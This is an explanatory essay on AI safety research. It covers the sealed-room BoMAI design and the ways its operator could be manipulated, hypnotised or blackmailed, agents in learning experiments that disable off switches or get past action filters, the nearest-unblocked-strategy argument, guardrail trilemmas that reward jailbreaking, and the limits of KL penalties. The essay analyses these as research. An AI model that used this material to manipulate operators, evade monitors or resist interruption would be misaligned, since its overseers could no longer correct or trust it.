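An operator enters the room and the door locks. BoMAI's only action at each step is to print a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

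No information may leave while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around each inner box and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. They estimate that the operator's job would still be much safer than coal mining. They also consider whether the operator could send signals out by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss the idea because a human body stops only about one every few years.

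BoMAI has a large collection of world-models, programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards for any sequence of outputs. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the outputs instead, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Michael Cohen explains in his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that a person does the exploring because the automatic methods he had considered would be insatiably curious, and might try killing everyone just to check whether that raised the reward.

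### Why outside influence earns nothing

Suppose BoMAI prints a message that will lead the operator, after leaving the room, to copy a program onto the internet. BoMAI would gain from this only if the outside world then affected a reward that BoMAI is maximising. Outside events do affect later episodes, because the operator brings their effects back into the room. But BoMAI maximises only the current episode's rewards, and the operator has entered all of them before the door opens. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from the system's decision through the outside world to the current reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the outside world.

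BoMAI doesn't gain from release either. Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI can get a reward of 0.6 at each. If it talks the operator into opening the door after step four, it loses the reward from the remaining six steps, which is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. BoMAI may still be able to give the answer $e$ from Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, which eventually leads to release, and an operator who reads it may still act on it later, but BoMAI no longer gets any extra reward for it. Cohen and colleagues call a system unambitious when affecting the outside world doesn't help it reach its objective.

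Ending the episode when the operator opens the door creates a different incentive, however. In the forum discussion, the commenter Wei Dai imagined an operator who lists symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the operator will leave and BoMAI will earn nothing for the remaining steps, so it earns more by saying no. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward at any time, and Cohen agreed that one reward could end the episode. The operator could then reward the correct answer before going to hospital.

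Another commenter asked whether BoMAI in episode 117 might trade favours with itself in episodes 116 and 118. Cohen answered that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, meaning it values an output only for what the output causes. Helping itself in a later episode would not cause reward in the current one.

### A true restriction and a believed one

The locked door physically closes off the room, but BoMAI plans with a world-model, which may be wrong about where rewards come from. When the operator types 0.6, the computer stores 0.6. One world-model might predict the number the operator types, and another might predict the number in the computer's memory. As long as nobody alters the memory, the two models fit the data equally well.

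They can still disagree about outputs that BoMAI has never tried, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Output | Reward the operator types | Reward in memory a year later |
|---|---|---|
| an honest answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a text that gets the operator to have the memory altered after leaving | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With the model of typed rewards, BoMAI gives the honest answer. With the model of stored rewards, it prints the other text and tries to influence the outside world, even though the room is perfectly sealed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives remove a real causal path from the model the system optimises in, whereas BoMAI's designers have to keep a path that doesn't exist out of the system's model.

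More data may not solve this problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent rewarded for a satisfactory state of the world may conclude that the reward itself satisfied people. No observation can refute that conclusion, so something else has to favour the harmless model. In a Bayesian system, this can be the prior, the probability each model has before any data arrive.

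### A penalty on memory

BoMAI's world-models are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. During an episode, while a model is predicting rewards, it can use only a short work tape with $\ell$ cells. Between episodes it has an unlimited tape but can't output anything. A model of typed rewards can simulate just the room while the door is shut and work out the outside events afterwards. A model of stored rewards has to predict, before the episode ends, what will happen to the memory later, so it must fit a simulation of part of the outside world onto the short tape.

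The prior makes this expensive. Other things being equal, a model's starting probability is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the model of stored rewards needs 20 more cells, then with $\beta = 1/2$ it starts out $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less probable. Both models predict the same data, so Bayes' rule never changes this ratio. (The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states as memory.)

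The argument works only if harmful models really do need more memory. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to a feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's outputs. The Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than $\mu$, a perfectly accurate model. Accuracy here concerns only the outputs that BoMAI's policy actually produces. From this assumption they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

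$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\exists\, i_0 \;\forall\, i > i_0:\; \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1.$$

Here $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the model that BoMAI plans with in episode $i$. A harsh enough memory penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models arbitrarily close to 1. The proof shows that the most probable model eventually becomes accurate and that, under a harsh penalty, it also ends up, with high probability, using no more memory than $\mu$. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

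The theorem gives no bound on $i_0$, the episode after which all the models are benign. Before then, BoMAI could plan with a harmful model any finite number of times, and once might be enough to cause harm. A harsher penalty also lowers the starting probability of $\mu$, which could slow learning. Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can adapt the idea, much as AlphaZero, a game-playing program, built on the older theory of minimax search. They also expect, by an argument they concede is hand-waving, that BoMAI will learn that an open door brings no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

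In the forum discussion, alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a result about the limit needed any special treatment of memory. He argued that a harmful model does damage when it leads the system to choose a different output, and that the model loses probability if the result contradicts its prediction, so it can mislead the system only finitely often. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on the system trying dangerous outputs along the way. Christiano thought this went beyond what the theorem establishes. They were discussing an earlier prior that penalised computing time, but Christiano's point also applies to the later theorem, which is also only about the limit.

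BoMAI is myopic by definition, but a trained neural network might not be. *Open Problems with Myopia* observes that a short horizon should discourage deception, which can mean giving up reward now for reward later, but warns that gradient descent, the usual training method, might still produce deceptive agents. In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues set out their biggest concerns about several approaches, including myopia. Cohen and Hutter, two of BoMAI's three designers, argue in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival, so they evidently don't think BoMAI has solved the problem.

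### Evidence from ten environments

To see whether the Space Requirements Assumption could be tested, Cohen and colleagues looked at the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its largest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of variables describing the environment's state for the size of the environment.

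Environments with more state variables generally had wider networks. The network for Mountain Car, which has two variables, had a width of 20, and the one for a simulated two-legged walker with 24 variables had a width of 400. But the network for a pendulum with three variables had a width of only 8, and the one for a harder version of the walker, also with 24 variables, had a width of 1,600. Task difficulty can evidently affect network width a great deal even when the number of variables stays the same.

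This is very weak evidence for the assumption. The networks were whatever people had happened to submit, and nobody had tried to make them as small as possible. They also mostly chose actions, whereas the assumption is about models that predict rewards. Most importantly, the assumption is about a room compared with the same room plus part of the outside world, and none of the ten environments was chosen to contain another in this way. Cohen and colleagues propose testing that comparison next and don't claim to have settled whether the assumption holds.

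A forum commenter questioned the earlier assumption about computing time. Predicting what the operator will do after leaving the room might help a model understand the operator's mind, and so predict the rewards the operator types while inside. If so, an accurate model might simulate the outside future anyway. Cohen accepted that such a simulation could be partly useful, but argued that his proof failed only if the simulation was perfectly useful. The same doubt applies to memory, because a harmful model might reuse the cells that a benign one needs to represent the operator's expectations.

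### The incentive that remains in the room

Even in the sealed room, BoMAI's text can affect its reward by changing the operator's opinion. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and that correctness helps only to the extent that the operator can recognise it. The forum post originally called the system "benign". Dai objected that it would still manipulate the operator into giving the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen agreed that the design guaranteed nothing about what happened to the operator. Cohen later changed the title to call the system "unambitious" instead.

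A convincing answer can easily be wrong even when the operator is a good judge. Suppose BoMAI considers 1,000 possible answers, of which 10 are correct. The operator would accept 95% of the correct answers and only 2% of the wrong ones, so about 10 correct and 20 wrong answers would earn full reward. If BoMAI picks among these at random, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. These numbers are invented, and a real system might find correct answers easier to produce. Training the operator to accept only 0.2% of wrong answers would cut the error rate to about one in six. But if a more capable system considered 100,000 answers, with still only 10 correct, about 95% of the answers this better-trained operator would accept would be wrong.

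Dai thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis or something similar would be the best way to earn reward if the answers were long enough and there were enough exchanges. He was particularly worried that BoMAI would talk the operator into a worldview that implied being generous to the AI. Another commenter concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen agreed with the logic but expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks. He suggested a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode at any sign of hypnosis.

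The same commenter thought the design might be safe because the operator is easy to manipulate. A system that can get full reward by manipulating the operator has no reason to try anything more difficult, but one facing an operator it can't manipulate might look for a way out of the room. Cohen disagreed. He thought the design is safe because the system has no outside goal, which is true only if the room is secure. If he is right, making the operator harder to manipulate doesn't make escape more attractive. If the room has an unknown leak, the commenter's concern applies again.

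### Correcting errors and refusing to act

Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception inside the room a dangerous failure, because people can change the set-up and try again. When a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team goes in to assess the next one. In the following episode, the team asks for the best argument that the new proposal will fail, and so learns to judge later proposals. In the forum discussion, Cohen gave the example of a cancer researcher who takes BoMAI's research proposal out of the room and tests it, and who would learn something even if the proposal were worthless.

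This works well if a laboratory can reveal the fault before anyone gets hurt, but less well for advice whose harm appears only after years or can't be undone. One commenter's example was advice to build wind farms, which might look good but kill birds and let pests multiply. BoMAI's episode would be over long before anyone noticed the harm. Dai pointed out a different problem with asking for counterarguments. Each one is also optimised to sound good, so the operator needs a reply to it, then a reply to that, and the number of possible arguments grows exponentially. Cohen accepted this, though he expected operators to get better at spotting bad reasoning.

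Correction also requires people who are still willing to make it. An operator who leaves the room with a new worldview may defend the faulty proposal and spread the ideas behind it. Cohen considered a catastrophe unlikely because BoMAI would gain nothing from this spread and so wouldn't optimise for it. Dai replied that ideas selected for their power over one person might be dangerous to others by accident. He also thought that repeated attempts increased the risk. If each new form of manipulation had a 1% chance of being catastrophic, discovering and blocking 50 forms one after another would carry a risk of about 39%, because $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$. The 1% is only an illustration, but trying again is safe only if every failure is recoverable.

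BoMAI could also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless it gets a high reward. It would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards, since it is indifferent to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat.

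Doing nothing is a good answer to an open threat, but it also means not using the advice, which is the reason for building the room. An operator who wants to use some of the advice has to know which parts are safe, and a highly persuasive system could have influenced that judgement too. An operator who isn't aware of any threat has no reason to refuse. The replies from Cohen and colleagues are therefore strongest when outsiders can check an answer independently, because the operator's opinion then matters less.

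Christiano also worried that someone relying on answers that merely look good would fall behind competitors whose AI advisers worked under fewer limits. Another commenter predicted that owners would disable the safety measures for this reason. Owners might benefit from releasing BoMAI even though BoMAI itself would not. Cohen answered that people who believed only the safety measures were preventing human extinction would keep them, and that his design didn't add to the pressure to build something dangerous.

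### Two debaters in the room

One variant aims for answers that are correct as well as convincing. It builds on AI safety via debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AI systems argue about a yes-or-no question and a person reads the exchange and decides. One system gets the reward if the person decides yes, and the other gets it if the person decides no. The hope is that fewer false arguments remain convincing when an intelligent opponent looks for flaws in them.

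Without a sealed room, either debater could gain by acquiring power and settling the debate by force. Cohen and colleagues put both debaters and the operator in one sealed room and make both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate ends. As before, this removes the reward for outside influence. The debaters' opposing rewards also give each a reason to expose the other's manipulation.

But each debater can exploit the operator's fear of manipulation. Dai imagined that debater A, about to lose, claims that its opponent, B, is manipulating the operator and that reading on would be dangerous. The operator shouldn't let B answer if the claim is true, but ignoring B gives A an unfair advantage if it is false. Cohen suggested that the operator stop reading B and give A a 25% chance of winning. Dai pointed out that B could then manipulate freely and still win 75% of the time when caught.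 The design works only if exposing manipulation is easier than manipulating, and neither of them knew how to check this without putting a person in the room with such a system.

### Rewarding better predictions

The other variant rewards BoMAI for what the operator learns. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. The outcome is logged once it is known. BoMAI tries to maximise the operator's expected score under the logarithmic rule from Hudson's example.

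If BoMAI estimates the probability at 80%, its expected score is −0.50 when the operator enters 80%, −0.69 when the operator enters 50%, and −0.93 when it has persuaded the operator to enter 99%. BoMAI still gains by changing the operator's mind, but only by moving the operator toward its own estimate, so flattery and false certainty no longer raise its expected score.

BoMAI could also score well by making its predictions come true, as the oracles in the previous section could. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having it predict the log as if its outputs couldn't affect it. This is another restriction on what BoMAI believes. After leaving the room, the operator may change the predicted events, but BoMAI doesn't consider this when planning. The sealed room is still necessary, because otherwise BoMAI could gain by taking power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

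Better predictions don't necessarily mean better understanding. In the forum post, Cohen discussed an earlier version in which the questions might be whether various compounds would suppress a protein. He thought that with a simple scoring rule, the system would advise the operator to say no every time, since most compounds don't work. If the prediction task had nothing to do with the operator's question, the system might ignore a question about curing cancer and teach some economics instead. Cohen suggested tying the prediction task to the question, which makes a useful answer more likely, provided someone can find a related event whose outcome will eventually be known.

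## Theory: how a learning agent responds to limits on its actions

BoMAI's designers specify how it plans. Most AI systems instead learn their policy through training, so a limit that applies during training can change what they learn. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motivations. A filter that blocks dangerous outputs controls options. But if the system trains with the filter in place, the filter may also affect its motivations, because getting past it can earn reward.

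### A decision process with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out which learning algorithms produce policies that resist a limit and which produce ones that ignore it. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

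In the standard model, whatever action the policy picks takes effect. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds an action selection function,

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which is the probability that $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy, and the behaviour that actually results the empirical policy. The two might differ because of a safety filter, a person who takes over the controls, or a damaged robot arm.

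Suppose that in state $s$ a constraint permits only the actions in a set $\mathcal{A}^C(s)$. As a selection function, it is

$$\mathcal{P}_A^C(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}^C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. If the assistant that writes weekly reports has a policy of threatening with probability 0.5, flattering with probability 0.3 and reporting truthfully with probability 0.2, a ban on threats makes $Z = 0.5$. The manager then receives flattery 60% of the time and the truth 40% of the time. The virtual policy hasn't changed, and still picks a threat half the time.

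The selection function takes the whole policy as input, so it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act, for instance by trying to interpret a neural network's inner workings.

### Two ways to resist a limit

Langlois and Everitt define two incentives. A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer the environment towards states where the limit has less effect, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that avoid triggering the limit in the current step. Such a policy might choose actions that the filter allows, or have a structure that an inspector would mistake for harmless.

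When a person enforces the limit, an agent can use manipulation either to loosen the limit or to evade it. If the assistant persuades its manager to stop having a colleague review the reports, it reaches a state where the limit restricts it less. If it words its flattery so that the colleague doesn't recognise it, the review continues but doesn't block it.

The exact definitions use influence diagrams. A limit affects which actions take effect, and it can also affect which policy training produces. The policy responds to the limit only if two paths lead from the limit to the same reward, one that passes through the policy and one that bypasses it. If the paths meet before the one through the policy reaches a state, the diagram allows an adversarial policy incentive. If they meet at a state or later, it allows an adversarial state incentive.

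### What the algorithm maximises

An invented example shows why algorithms differ. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. It can walk through a corridor and reach the goal on its second step, for a reward of 0.9. But half the time, an operator stops it midway through the corridor, and the episode ends with no reward. The agent can also spend one step disabling the operator's stop button and then reach the goal for certain on its third step, for a reward of 0.81.

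Reward maximisation picks the policy with the highest average reward in practice. Evolution strategies work this way: they try many policies and keep the ones that score best. Going straight through the corridor earns only 0.45 on average, so the chosen policy disables the button. This objective allows both adversarial incentives because it depends on everything that affects the reward, including the limit.

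Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. Its estimates aim to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. The selection function doesn't appear in this equation. When the operator stops the agent, Q-learning records that the action "stop" earned nothing, while "walk on" keeps its value of 1 from the times it took effect. The maximum value in the corridor is therefore 1, the direct route has an estimated value of 0.9, and the agent doesn't press the button. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfies this objective exactly when it is optimal for the same environment without any limit, so such a policy has neither adversarial incentive.

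Sarsa, another classic algorithm, uses the value of the next action, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best one. When actions are modified, "the next action" could mean the one the policy picks or the one that takes effect. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy picks and ends up ignoring the limit, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes effect. Half the time that action is "stop", so the direct route is worth 0.45 and the agent disables the button.

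Empirical Sarsa still has no adversarial policy incentive. Suppose a filter blocks nine threats in ten and sends nothing in their place, which scores 0. A threat that gets through earns 0.9, and flattery earns 0.8. A reward-maximising agent switches to flattery because threats now earn only 0.09 on average. An empirical Sarsa agent still values a threat at 0.9, because $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action that takes effect, so it keeps choosing threats. Its values account for limits on its future actions but not on its current one.

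A learner that ignores the limit estimates the value of lifting it at zero, because its estimates already assume that every action is available. The agent then has no reason to seek to have the limit lifted, but its objective is no better. It can also perform badly, because it may head for a state that is valuable only if it can take a forbidden action there.

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the unrestricted values only if every action takes effect in every state infinitely often. An action that the operator always blocks never takes effect, so its estimated value never changes from where it started. This guarantee therefore fits occasional interventions better than permanent bans. In some environments, no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's equations, so that algorithm has nothing to converge to.

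### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In the Off-Switch environment, the agent walks to a goal past a cell where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the switch. In the Whisky-Gold environment, a bottle of whisky lies on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random moves then replace 90% of the agent's choices. Langlois and Everitt made this grid smaller than the original and biased the random moves away from the goal, so that drinking would still leave the agent worse off.

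Each algorithm ran 15 times in each environment. The table shows what the trained policies were most likely to do at their first opportunity.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

The same algorithms leave the switch alone and ignore damage to themselves. In both environments, something changes the agent's actions after its policy has picked them, and these algorithms don't take such changes into account. Virtual Sarsa's results were less stable than they appear in the table, because individual runs in the Off-Switch environment alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think a fixed learning rate caused this. In a third environment, where a supervisor relied on simulation, the algorithms again differed as the theory predicts.

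Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This contradicts Leike and colleagues' suggestion that the important difference is between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning.

A designer can get good behaviour in both environments by choosing which changes to the agent's actions the algorithm takes into account. If Q-learning records the action the policy chose, and treats the random move caused by the whisky as part of the environment's response, it learns that whisky lowers its score. If it records only the action carried out during an interruption at the off switch, it never learns that interruptions lower its score. This method works only when a change depends on the policy's choice in the current state, and the designer must know in advance which changes are safety measures and which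 are harmful.

### From tables to current systems

These proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state. A language model can't do this, because there are far too many possible conversations. Developers also usually fine-tune language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The full version of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* includes one small test of such a method, REINFORCE. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the selection function favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action, and so averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning always picked the best action and averaged −0.46. Unlike any of the other algorithms, REINFORCE split its choices about equally between the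 best two actions, and it averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses a policy-gradient learner when a fixed second policy takes over in certain states. The steps the second policy controls contribute nothing to the update, so the agent learns only from its own steps. But policy-gradient methods normally credit each step with the rewards that follow it, and takeovers affect those rewards. The agent could therefore still learn to avoid states where takeovers happen, which is the adversarial state incentive.

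For language models, I would expect what the training process records to matter more than which algorithm it uses.

Suppose a filter sits between the model and the user, and training adjusts the model based on the text it produced and the score that followed. The filter is then part of the environment, and text that gets past it scores higher than text it blocks. By the same reasoning as in the whisky case, even Q-learning would learn to get around a filter if the algorithm recorded the action the agent proposed. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

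More recent work applies these ideas beyond tabular learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the modified-action process to drones that see only part of their surroundings and whose supervisors temporarily take control. This shows that the framework is useful for larger problems, but the convergence proofs don't carry over. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), two algorithms trained a simulated craft to land while a rule based on its vertical speed triggered interventions. Both learned to avoid interventions, but one did so by staying away from the ground, while the other learned to land. The result shows how easily a learner can satisfy a limit by staying away from the places where it applies, at the expense of the task. It isn't evidence of resistance to oversight, because avoiding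 interventions was the aim of the training.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a different doubt, about whether incentives can be read off diagrams at all. Its example is the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which optimises predicted clicks so that it gains nothing by shifting users' opinions. If designers fit the click predictor to data from past users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the trained policy. The system's behaviour then adapts to how it influences people, even though the diagram shows no such incentive. *Discovering Agents* lists Langlois and Everitt's work among the applications this puts in doubt. Their classification of incentives relies on diagrams, but their result that Q-learning ignores limits follows from the equations and is unaffected.

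### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers can also write a prohibition into the objective as a penalty. Q-learning ignores an override but responds to a penalty, because the penalty is part of the reward. Every algorithm in the table would then look for the best action that avoids the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this action will often be very similar to the prohibited one.

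Let $U_i$ be the system's objective after $i$ rounds of correction, and $X_i$ the best plan it can find. The designers dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$ that is meant to cover everything wrong with it:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i.$$

The system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to carry out new plans. The best of these, $X_{i+1}$, differs from $X_i$ just enough to avoid the penalty.

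The essay follows the heroin example through several such rounds. When the designers penalise heroin, the AI moves on to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalise all forcible drugging, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it. When they penalise those plans too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Nobody had asked the system to influence anyone, but persuasion became its best remaining plan because the designers had ruled out the more direct ones.

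As the first section noted, the argument assumes a system that searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, a domain too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans, and designers who can't completely define what they value there. Chess is rich, but a program can recognise a won position exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. An exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated, even though the word "poisonous" sounds simple, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of "harmful". He adds that people often respond to a new law by finding something similar to do that obeys the letter of it.

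The story also depends on the system becoming more capable between corrections. If it does, good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch is adequate, since the system may not have found the next plan yet. In the story, the last plan appears only after the AI has become capable enough to prevent further corrections.

A commenter on the essay accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion. He thinks a design that maximises something while ruling out bad solutions one at a time is so obviously hopeless that sensible developers won't build it. He therefore sees the problem as a reason to avoid explicit objectives altogether, and not as a great threat to other designs. Yudkowsky thinks they disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expects that even systems built to do what people approve of will do so somewhere. If Yudkowsky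 is right, the argument applies directly to the assistant, because it maximises approval.

### The trilemma of aligned delegation

Users of a restricted system may also have a reason to get around the restriction. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, studies whether users do best by honestly describing what they want to a proxy, such as a language model, that then acts on their behalf.

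The actions that some description can get the proxy to take are its reachable actions. Let $a^*$ be the reachable action that is best for the user, and assume that no other is equally good. A guardrail is any rule that changes the proxy's chosen action into another reachable one. Dube defines three properties:

- A guardrail is **binding** if an honest description leads to some action other than $a^*$.
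- It is **truthful** if no other description gets the user a better result than the honest one.
- It is **capability-preserving** if some description still leads to $a^*$.

No guardrail can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding at once. If a guardrail is capability-preserving, some description still leads to $a^*$. If it is also truthful, the honest description does at least as well as any other. Since $a^*$ is the only best action, the honest description must lead to $a^*$ too, so the guardrail isn't binding.

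Dube illustrates this with an auction. A user values an item at 200. A rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and the winner pays their own bid. Bidding $b$ wins with probability $b/300$, so the expected gain is

$$u(b) = (200 - b) \times \frac{b}{300}.$$

The best bid is 100, with an expected gain of 33.3. A good proxy bids half of whatever value the user reports. Now add a soft cap, which leaves bids up to 40 unchanged and keeps only 40% of anything above that. An honest report of 200 produces a bid of 100, which the cap lowers to $40 + 0.4 \times 60 = 64$. The expected gain falls to 29.0. A user who claims a value of 380 gets a bid of 190, which the cap lowers to exactly 100. Lying is therefore worth 4.3. Two other caps show the alternatives:

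| Guardrail | Final bid after an honest report | Expected gain | Best gain from any report | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard cap at 150 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | binding |
| soft cap above 40 | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3 | truthful |
| hard cap at 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 21.3 | capability-preserving |

Dube ran the soft-cap auction with 25 language models as proxies, and exaggerating led to a better result with every one. He imposed the cap himself, so the experiment illustrates the theorem and doesn't measure any model's safety training.

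A guardrail's effect depends on whether it acts before or after the proxy chooses. A filter applied afterward can leave the user better off lying, as the soft cap does. If the proxy picks the best of the allowed actions, honesty is optimal, though the user may lose access to $a^*$. When Dube offered five models a menu of allowed bids, four picked the best one for an honest user. Telling the same models the formula for the cap worked less well, because three overcorrected.

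The theorem is about the user's incentives and doesn't show that the proxy has any. It also measures capability by what the user wants. If a user wants text that will manipulate somebody, the guardrail is meant to withhold the best version of that text, so the lost capability isn't a defect. The trilemma is a real problem when a limit also interferes with legitimate requests. Honest users then learn to rephrase or exaggerate, which Dube identifies as the incentive behind prompt engineering and jailbreaking.

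### Staying close to a trusted policy

A soft limit removes no actions but makes unusual ones expensive. Developers of language models commonly start from a base policy $\beta$, a model trained to predict human text, and limit how far further training can move the new policy $\pi$ away from it. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

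The penalty for always taking an action to which the base policy gives a probability of 1% is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the base policy gives an action a probability of zero, the penalty for any chance of taking it is infinite.

The usual method subtracts this cost from the reward. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) gives the standard objective, which in the present notation is

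$$J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. It also warns that this objective gives only limited guarantees of safety during training.

For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\beta(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. Suppose the assistant can either flatter, for a reward of 0.8, or report truthfully, for a reward of 0.6, and the base policy flatters 1% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the trained assistant flatters about 7% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.02$, it flatters 99.6% of the time. The incentive to manipulate exists in both cases, and the penalty only changes how often the assistant acts on it.

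### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit can fail even when the people whose behaviour the base policy predicts would never do anything harmful. The base policy only predicts what these people do, so a system can stay close to it without staying close to them. Suppose the people never take some action, but the base policy can't rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The base policy is still very accurate, but a system that copies it exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the base policy and an infinite one from the people.

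A system trained for reward can seek out such errors as well as copy them, particularly in situations unlike anything in the data, where a careful predictor has to assign some probability to many possible behaviours. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives a higher starting probability to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs.

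For any event $E$ that has never happened and any hypothesis about people's behaviour, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, so it starts out less probable, but no data can lower its probability relative to the first until $E$ happens. As with BoMAI's world-models, only the prior can separate them. BoMAI's prior penalises the harmful model, but here a preference for simple programs keeps the harmful hypothesis plausible, because "get as much reward as possible" takes few words to specify.

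If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least about a millionth of the original's probability. Once $E$ happens, a system can switch to the reward-maximising policy for a total cost of about 14 nats, however long it goes on acting. In general, the cost is at most a constant multiple of

$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, $U$ is the objective, and $d$ is a small constant. In the last term, $v$ is the value the system aims for, just below the maximum, and $\xi$ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far.

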